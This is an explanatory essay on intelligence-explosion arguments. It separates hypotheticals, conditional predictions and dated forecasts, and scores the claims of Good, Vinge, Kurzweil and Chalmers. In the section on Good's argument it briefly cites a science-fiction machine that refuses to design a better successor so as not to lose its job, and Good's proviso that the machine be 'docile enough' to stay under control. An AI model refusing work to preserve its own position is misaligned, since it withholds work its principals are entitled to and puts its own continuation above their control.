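# The Singularity as hypothetical or forecast, and the evidence each requires

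## What an intelligence explosion is, and three ways to assert one

An intelligence explosion is a supposed process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next faster or larger, until they far exceed human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and the Singularity is the break in human history that an intelligence explosion would cause. Some writers treat the explosion as a possibility to think through, others claim that it would follow if AI systems took over AI research, and others expect it by a particular year. Evidence for one of these assertions may not support the next.

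The mechanism is a feedback loop. People improve AI by having ideas, writing code and running experiments, and AI systems already do part of that work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in two parts: as AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, which suggests that a larger workforce could speed it up. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else, however, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time however many researchers there are.

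The loop can also run through hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software improvement will probably be automated first, and it has the shortest delays, because each round requires only training new models, while each round of chip production requires building new factories. An explosion might need improvements in software alone, in software and chip technology, or in all three.

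Recursive self-improvement refers to the loop itself, which can exist without an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work, and even where the gains soon taper off. A loop without an explosion could still matter a great deal. If AI made research ten times faster but never sped it up further, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress.

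### What "Singularity" means

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings that later writers had given the word "Singularity". Much of the confusion comes from treating runaway self-improvement, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a mathematical infinity as the same thing.

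Runaway self-improvement is the feedback loop continuing until it produces superintelligence. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

The prediction horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the Singularity its name. The argument is that you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because anyone who could predict its moves could play chess at its level. The future after superhuman AI would therefore be unpredictable, but the argument doesn't rule out forecasting when superhuman AI will arrive.

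In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, built a toy model of one in 1985. In it, AIs take over the work of doubling computing speeds, and each doubling makes them twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the endless series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to only four years. By then computing speed has passed every finite level. Some growth equations in economics behave the same way. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes the usual view that such a model stops matching reality at some earlier point, for instance because designing and training a new AI system always takes some time.

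Sandberg noted that the mathematical sense of "singularity" has done some harm by leading people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Their objection is sound against a literal infinity but not against the feedback loop, which could remain finite and still go far beyond human ability.

Mixing the meanings can also produce a story that contradicts itself. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI. As Yudkowsky pointed out, this contradicts both the prediction horizon, which rules out such descriptions, and runaway self-improvement, under which progress would outpace the old trend.

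### Hypothetical, conditional prediction, forecast

A hypothetical is a supposition whose consequences people explore without claiming that it is likely. For example, someone might ask who would be in control if AI systems began to build ever better AI systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, introduces the intelligence explosion as a "hypothetical scenario". Whoever proposes a hypothetical has to show that it is coherent, which the story about 2099 is not, but doesn't need evidence that it will happen. They also have to show that it deserves attention, because there are endless coherent suppositions and people can't study them all. The usual reason for choosing the intelligence explosion is that the stakes are enormous and the chance is not negligible. Saying that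 the chance is not negligible is already a modest claim about probability.

A conditional prediction is a claim that one thing will follow if another happens, such as "If AI systems come to do nearly all AI research, AI progress will run away." Someone can make this prediction without believing that AI systems will ever do so, but they need some reason to think that the extra research labour would outweigh the bottlenecks.

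Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about the link. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports responses to an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents typically put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60%, an answer that had barely changed since 2016. A separate question asked respondents to assume that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the median answer, a 20% chance of explosive growth within the following two years. This estimate may be lower partly because the period is shorter and partly because the first question used the word "could", since a person can half accept that a loop could have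 some effect while thinking it improbable that it would. Neither number is a forecast, because neither includes the chance that such machines are ever built.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, ideally with a probability and a date, such as "There is a 24% chance that an intelligence explosion will begin before 2040." It requires everything a conditional prediction requires, plus a case that the condition will be met in time. It also requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for judging whether the forecast was right. Such a rule is hard to write for an intelligence explosion. The interview study's glossary describes the explosion as AI building ever more advanced AI, resulting in exponential growth in capabilities. But at least one widely used measure of AI capability has grown exponentially for years with human researchers in charge, so a forecast that resolved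 on exponential growth alone might already have come true. "Technological progress more than ten times faster within five years" is a much stricter test, though someone would still have to decide how to measure technological progress.

Finally, a forecaster needs a track record that can be scored. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it occurs and 0.81 if it does not. Over many forecasts, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly the probabilities they believe.

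A scenario, a detailed story of how events could unfold, can belong to any of these kinds. It is a hypothetical if its writer only wants readers to picture the events, and a forecast if the writer calls it likely and puts dates on it. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance of coming true.

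### Popper on prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar distinction in the mid-twentieth century in criticizing historicism, the doctrine that the social sciences should foretell the course of history. Marxism was his main example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he separated conditional scientific predictions ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Most scientific predictions are conditional, such as the prediction that water in a kettle will boil if it is heated enough.

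Popper accepted that scientists sometimes make unconditional predictions, which they get by adding a fact to a conditional prediction. For example, a doctor who knows that people with scarlet fever develop a certain rash can predict the rash after finding that a patient has scarlet fever. Over long periods, Popper argued, this works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Society is not such a system, but the solar system is, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses.

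He also argued that a trend, unlike a law, can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so a trend alone cannot support a prediction. He further argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, which rules out predicting a history that depends on that knowledge.

A dated forecast of an intelligence explosion has both problems. Forecasters tend to start from trends, such as growth in computing power, and the event they forecast would consist largely of discoveries that nobody has yet made. The flat denial, "there will never be an intelligence explosion", is also an unconditional statement about future knowledge. Even the conditional form lacks the kind of evidence behind Popper's kettle example, because people have boiled water countless times but nobody has yet watched AI systems take over AI research completely.

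Critics have disputed Popper's claim that a science of history is impossible. Hudelson, in a 1980 reply summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that Popper had not shown that there cannot be laws of social development. Popper's argument is also stronger against claims of certainty than against claims of probability. Someone who cannot say what a future discovery will be may still have grounds for thinking that someone will probably make it within ten years. These objections leave intact Popper's demand that forecasters who make an unconditional prediction state the condition it rests on and their reasons for thinking that the condition will hold.

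### Putting numbers on the claims

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to the automation of AI research by some date, and a probability of 0.3 to an explosion if that automation happens. Leaving aside other routes to an explosion, the probability of both is the product:

P(automation and explosion) = P(automation) × P(explosion, given automation) = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

If overwhelming evidence for automation raised the first factor from 0.8 to 1, the probability of an explosion would rise only from 0.24 to 0.3. Raising the second factor from 0.3 to 0.6 instead would double the probability to 0.48. Better coding agents, or a laboratory's announcement that AI writes most of its code, bear mainly on the first factor. They may also bear slightly on the second if they reveal how much faster research goes as a result, but that speed has to be measured separately.

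The product can also hide where people disagree. A second person who accepts the 0.3 but gives automation a probability of only 0.1 arrives at 0.03. The two agree on what automation would do and disagree only about whether it will happen, but their products alone may make them look like a believer and a sceptic about the intelligence explosion.

How far should a new observation move such numbers? Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a convenient form in odds:

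posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* illustrates the rule with a medical test, where the prior odds are the ratio of sick to healthy patients and the likelihood ratio is how many times more often sick patients test positive than healthy ones.

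If a person gives the explosion a probability of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. An observation that is ten times as probable if there will be an explosion than if there will not raises the odds to 10 to 99, and the probability to 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%. The claim is still unlikely despite this strong evidence, but a second, independent observation of the same strength would raise its probability to about 50%. This is the arithmetic behind the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule does not determine the initial 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent starting point, while others want further constraints, such as spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

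A prior probability of 0 or 1 makes evidence useless. If the prior is 0, the prior odds are also 0, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio still gives 0. No observation can lower a prior of 1. Dogmatism here means holding either prior on a question that evidence could bear on. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid such priors after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have assigned a small probability even to the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change one's mind.

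Philosophers dispute whether a prior of 0 is always a fault. If someone spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin, they assign probability 0 to the bias being exactly one half, and this seems coherent. But that zero arises because one half is a single point on a continuous scale. It doesn't justify assigning 0 or 1 to the broad claim that an intelligence explosion will someday happen.

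A very low prior is different, because evidence can still overcome it, though with difficulty. Someone who puts the explosion at one in a million needs six independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, to reach even odds. Someone with a prior of 50% can be harder to move if they treat every observation as equally probable whether or not an explosion is coming, since neither a year of fast progress nor a year of slow progress would then change their estimate.

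## Good, Vinge and Kurzweil: forecasts with dates

I. J. Good (1965) made a conditional prediction and, about 45 pages later, a dated forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He first argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. In his conclusions, he added that people would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. The argument is much better known than the forecast. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2026), says in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that he had only ever seen people cite the paper for the paragraph containing the argument.

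### Good's argument, step by step

Good began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is very demanding, since a machine that outdid every mathematician but designed computers badly would not meet it. It also leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine.

He then added the premise that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. Few people would dispute this, although building and testing a machine also takes factories, materials and time.

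Good inferred from the definition and the premise that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This seems right, at least for one round of design. If people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, a far better designer should be able to improve on their work.

However, an explosion needs many rounds of improvement. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% more capable, which designs one that is 25% more capable again, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good inferred, yet they all remain less than two and a half times as capable as the first. Good assumed, without arguing for it, that the gains wouldn't shrink like this. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated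 the argument with explicit conditions.

Good also made an assumption about cost. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that they could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gave no reason for choosing double, but his argument depends heavily on that guess to get from a machine that matches people to one that far surpasses them.

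Good also considered whether the machine would cooperate. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good thought that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument that an intelligence explosion would happen doesn't depend on this proviso, which concerns whether the explosion would go well for people.

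### "More probable than not"

In his conclusions, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He introduced these conclusions as primarily his own opinions.

Good offered no calculation for the date, and some of his numbers counted against it. He thought that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 each. He thought the likely funding was at most a "millikeynes", or about £100 million, which was a thousandth of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world by one estimate. But he also expected great advances in miniaturization, and he thought that what people and computers achieved together by about 1980 would attract large grants.

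Good was more accurate about what the machine would be like. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, which people would educate partly through positive and negative reinforcement. This fairly describes the leading AI systems of 2026, although they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons.

Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online archive of AI predictions, lists the forecast as incorrect because no machine had matched general human intelligence by the end of the twentieth century. But Good claimed only that the probability was more than one half. If he meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, against 0.25 for someone who said 50%. That is a poor score, but a single miss cannot show that 60% was unreasonable in 1965.

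Good's conditional prediction concerned what would happen after people built an ultraintelligent machine. Nobody built one, so the missed date did not test that prediction, though it does bear on whether anybody ever will. Suppose someone in 1965 gave a 55% chance to an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century, a 35% chance to a later one, and a 10% chance to there never being one. When the century ends without the machine, the remaining 45% becomes the new whole. Leaving aside everything else this person learned in those years, the chance of a later machine rises to 35 ÷ 45, or about 78%, and the chance of "never" rises to 10 ÷ 45, or about 22%. The missed date gives them no reason to change their estimate of what such a machine would do.

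Since Good's missed date doesn't count against his conditional prediction, defenders of the argument can't cite his reputation for having seen the mechanism early as evidence for anyone's dates.

When Vernor Vinge quoted Good in 1993, he joined Good's argument and forecast into one passage, replacing the pages between them with an ellipsis, and left out Good's remark that the conclusions were his opinions. Readers who knew Good only through this quotation could easily take the date to be the last step of the argument.

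### Vinge's window

Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract, he wrote that "within thirty years" people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the body, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within those thirty years, and he based this prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

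Vinge then reported the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. To avoid this ambiguity, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

This was an improvement because it gave calendar dates for both ends of the forecast. It was also more lenient, since thirty years from 1993 is 2023. But "surprised" doesn't specify a probability, since a person might be surprised by something they had given a 20% chance, or only by something they had given 2%.

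Vinge cited a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. That gives a range of 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own window for the Singularity. But a minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If they were right, Vinge wrote, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power, and there might never be a Singularity.

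Vinge was also more confident because he saw several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might become intimately linked with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Having four routes strengthens the forecast only if one can fail without the others failing too. Vinge acknowledged that three of them depended on better hardware. In notes added in 2003, included in the reprinted essay *Technological Singularity* (2013), he said the same of the biological route, so a stall in hardware would delay all four.

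In the same notes he called his window still reasonable, but he also gave what he now considered the strongest argument against a Singularity, that people might build computers with enough raw power and never learn to organize the parts into something superhuman. He put this half-seriously as a counterpoint to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His counterpoint was that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in computing power would yield only linear improvement in what computers could do. The Singularity could therefore fail to come even if the hardware trend continued as Vinge expected.

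### Looking for signs of the opposite

Vinge spent much of the following decade on alternatives. In a 2005 talk at the USENIX conference, he recommended working with several scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. He thought this gave people more flexibility than "betting the farm on one vision of the future", but conceded that no set of scenarios covers every surprise.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) applied this method to his own forecast. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the necessary software. Large projects to exploit increasingly powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Customers then stop wanting faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. By 2040, the Singularity's enthusiasts are old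 and it still has not happened.

He then described three possible long-term futures: a return to the nuclear standoff, a peaceful golden age, and repeated cycles of collapse and recovery. Vinge gave these hypotheticals no dates or probabilities. The signs he listed are more useful, because they let people notice before 2030 if the forecast is going wrong. By late 2026, demand for hardware had instead risen, with a boom in data centres for AI. This is evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams as Vinge described it, though the boom could still end.

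In the 2007 talk Vinge still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. Its probability could still be well below one half, because the claim assumes that no catastrophe comes first and requires only that the Singularity be more likely than each of the other outcomes.

Three years later, in notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) reported that friends were asking him whether the world was on schedule. He answered yes and kept his window of 2005 to 2030. As evidence he pointed out that computers had reached petaflops, or a thousand trillion calculations per second, and so were keeping up with Moravec's projections. This was the same hardware trend he had started from, so it showed only that the trend had continued. It did not resolve the doubt he had raised in 2003 about whether anyone could write the software.

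### Was Vinge wrong?

The Boys Who Cried AI entry *Vernor Vinge* marks Vinge's prediction as closed and incorrect. It quotes the abstract, gives 2023 as the predicted year, and explains that the thirty years ended without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era. Whether this verdict is right depends on which of Vinge's sentences one scores.

The sentence quoted by the archive predicts the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, but the archive scored Vinge as if he had predicted superhuman intelligence itself. A defender might say that the means existed by 2023, because hardware was powerful enough, and that people had not yet learned to use it. A critic might reply that powerful hardware is not the means if nobody knows how to program it. Vinge's prediction that the human era would end "shortly after" has no date of its own.

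The archive could have made a stronger case from the body of the essay, where Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, a deadline that passed in March 2023.

The early end of Vinge's window was right, because no superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, at least on any demanding definition. The late end remains open through 2030. Vinge added the window to make his claim more specific, so it is the best candidate for his considered forecast. It is also fair to hold him to the abstract, because many people read nothing else. The fairest entry would mark the abstract's thirty-year prediction wrong and leave the window open.

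All of this assumes that people would recognise superhuman intelligence if they saw it. In 2010 Vinge described the event as the creation of beings "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". No system did so by March 2023. If a machine only had to beat the best humans at some difficult task, the event happened in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. In his essay, Vinge also counted people working closely with computers as a route to superhuman intelligence, and remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If full marks on such tests were the criterion, superhuman intelligence existed in 1993, and the date Vinge forecast was too late.

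He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's. He suggested that a thousand years of dog thoughts might not add up to a single human insight. He didn't make clear in the essay whether the weak form would satisfy the forecast. The essay also doesn't allow for the "soft takeoff" he discussed in 2003, a gradual transition lasting decades or even more than a century, which might have no single date to compare with the window.

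The roboticist Rodney Brooks has shown how to avoid some of these problems. In January 2018 he published a list of technology predictions, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) explains their labels. "NET" means no earlier than a given date, "BY" means by that date, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Each label determines when he can mark a prediction right or wrong, which he does by colour. Vinge's window amounts to a NET of 2005 and a BY of 2030, so the NET prediction could be scored long before 2023. Such labels settle the dates but not the definitions, and later scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027* have had to deal with both.

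### Kurzweil's curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave more precise dates than Vinge. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level intelligence in computers by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, according to David Honigmann's summary in *The Spectator* (2024).

Kurzweil made his forecasts by extrapolating trends. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, he argued that computing power had long grown faster than exponentially and that, if this continued, about $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain by around 2020. Scientists would then reverse-engineer the brain's structure, which would let them build machines that could pass for human in conversation by around 2030. Runaway growth in AI would follow, which Kurzweil considered inevitable.

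Extending the curve can suggest when hardware will reach a certain speed, but the date for reverse-engineering the brain and the claim about runaway growth need separate support. The Singularity itself would also be hard to verify. Kurzweil defined it, in a passage Williams quotes in a review for *Philosophy Now*, as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and someone could argue that this has already happened. His 2029 date for human-level machine intelligence is easier to check, though people would still have to agree on a test.

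Kurzweil did have a track record. He made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assessed the 2009 predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Armstrong split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to judge them. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked as true, weakly true, "cannot decide", weakly false or false. One volunteer rated all 172, and together the nine made 531 assessments.

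Armstrong published the rules in a companion post. Kurzweil got two extra years, so a prediction counted if it was true by 2011. Assessors were not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. A prediction had to be clear enough in advance that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. Obvious predictions carried no penalty, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

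The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46%, and could not decide on the rest. A separate group, working through a volunteering website called Youtopia, rated 30% true and 57% false. This group chose which predictions to rate, so its result is less reliable. Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as right in one assessment of his own, and 127 of 147 in another. Differences in how each side divided the book into predictions may explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

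Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 assessors. About 24% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and about 65% were false or weakly false. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, most of them about virtual reality, and rated all five false. They gave the best rating to the prediction that the existence of a human underclass would still be an issue.

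These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well other people would have done. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were, but he had no base rate to compare it with. One commenter objected that the assessors had split a single forecast in two, counting both the prediction of intelligent highways and the accompanying remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The highways had not appeared, so the remark was trivially true, yet it counted as a correct prediction. Many of the predictions also depended on the same trends in computing and were likely to succeed or fail together, so the 172 statements are much weaker evidence than 172 independent predictions would be.

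The scorings offer some guidance about Kurzweil's larger forecasts. He did worse at twenty years than at ten, and he published his 2029 date 24 years in advance. Another commenter noted in 2020 that carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon chips, contrary to Kurzweil's prediction, but that speech recognition, machine translation and neural networks had all come into wide use, some only in the previous few years. This suggests that he overestimated changes in hardware and was more reliable about software, the opposite of what one would expect from a forecaster who extended hardware trends. None of the scored predictions was about an intelligence explosion, so they cannot show whether he is right about 2045.

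### Quiggin's review

The Australian economist John Quiggin accepted more of Kurzweil's premises than most critics did. His *Singularity draft review* (2005) dismissed Kurzweil's claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology but took Moore's Law seriously. He noted that Kurzweil had a few passionate supporters and that far more people mocked him. He also observed that rapid progress was confined to a narrow part of life. For example, his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship.

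Quiggin asked what would happen to the economy if computers became a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. People might use them for much the same things as before, at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with photography and music, and each activity would then improve at the pace of computing. He estimated that technical progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. An economy growing at 70% a year would be about fourteen times larger after five years.

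Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, a measure of how much more computing people buy as its price falls. If the elasticity is above one, total spending on computing rises as the price falls, and if it is below one, spending falls. For example, if the price fell a thousandfold, total spending would roughly quadruple at a constant elasticity of 1.2 and shrink to about a quarter at 0.8. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth continues at its familiar rate only if the elasticity is very close to one.

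He suggested that it might stay there because many problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying the amount of computation. Exponential growth in computing would then produce slow progress on the problems themselves, which is much the same idea as Vinge's half-serious counterpoint to Moore's Law.

A reader, Tyler Emerson, objected in the comments that computing power had grown exponentially for a hundred years through five technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. He thought anyone who expected the growth to slow needed extraordinary evidence. Another reader replied that plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. The record gives some reason to expect the trend to survive another change of technology, since it has survived several. But Emerson added that such trends were better for seeing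 the general direction of events than for dating the Singularity.

Quiggin was "unconvinced that the Singularity is near", but he did not rule out unprecedented growth driven by information technology. He argued that even a small probability of such growth would change the expected returns on investments substantially and make the hypothetical worth planning for.

Quiggin republished the review twice in late 2026. The October version, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), has the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". This repeats Platt's complaint, which is fair criticism of forecasters who keep moving their dates, but it doesn't fit the date in the book under review. Kurzweil's date of 2045 was 40 years away when he predicted it and 19 years away by October 2026.

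In November, Quiggin (2026) applied his old test to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. If superintelligent agents arrived, he wrote, AI would grow so fast that it took over the economy. Otherwise, AI might transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but have little effect on others, and investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found this second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the time, citing a chart that showed spending on AI had flattened even as prices fell, but added that no one could tell for sure. Flat spending is evidence about demand for today's AI systems, but much weaker evidence about demand for superintelligent agents or whether anyone will build them.

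## Chalmers's argument: a conclusion with conditions and no near date

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, restated Good's argument without its near date. He presented his version at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009 and published it as *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010). He concluded that there will be superintelligence within centuries unless something stops people or machines from creating it. He set out the argument as numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

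### The premises and their qualifiers

Chalmers distinguished three levels of intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
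2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the latter. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which adds a century or so to the first deadline.

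A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, such as people deciding not to build AI+, governments forbidding it, or AI+ systems preferring not to create successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

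The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. But the conclusion can be improbable even if each premise is probable. For example, if the premises have probabilities of 60%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all three are true is only about 34%.

Chalmers stated a probability only for the first step, human-level AI. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived within the next three decades, but that his credence that it would arrive before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". He thought that the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to the date. Vinge accepted much the same mechanism but said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2030.

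### From brains to AI, and from AI to AI+

One of Chalmers's two arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. By a machine he meant a system of parts that interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and he saw little reason to think that the brain is an exception. Emulating it would mean simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The emulation would count as AI because Chalmers measured intelligence, for this purpose, by behaviour alone. He therefore did not need to answer the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that an emulated brain might still lack a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce. Chalmers answered that engineers might build machines that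 use those processes too.

His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later examined a problem with this argument. Evolution might produce intelligent beings on only a tiny fraction of planets, but all of those beings would find that it had worked on their own planet. Our existence would then be weak evidence that the task is easy. Intelligence that evolved separately in other animals, such as octopuses, is better evidence, because we would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent. Chalmers found their discussion convincing enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

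Neither argument gives a date. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever structure remained, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". In the original paper, he had acknowledged that the AI pioneers' long record of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment should lower people's confidence.

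Chalmers based the second premise on what he called extendible methods. A method of creating intelligence is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because parents have no easy way to make it produce more intelligent children. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

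There is a gap between the first two premises. Brain emulation is the main support for the first, but it isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers suggested that emulated researchers on fast hardware could help find another method that is extendible. The gap matters less if AI comes from machine learning, which developers use to build the leading systems of 2026. An opponent could still say that human intelligence happens to be at or near the upper limit. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached that limit.

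### The proportionality thesis

The explosion depends on the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had assumed something like this without stating it.

Chalmers also gave a version that doesn't mention intelligence, for readers who doubt that it is a single measurable thing. Let G be some other capacity, such as programming ability, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that a system x can build into another system. The thesis then holds that whenever system a has more of G than system b,

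G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

In words, if one system is a 10% better programmer than another, the best programmer it can create is at least 10% better than the best the other can create. Suppose people can create a system 10% better at programming than themselves. By the thesis, that system can create one at least 10% better still. After n generations the level is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human one, so it passes a hundred times the human level within 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, the possibility Good left open, the systems never get more than about 21% better than people.

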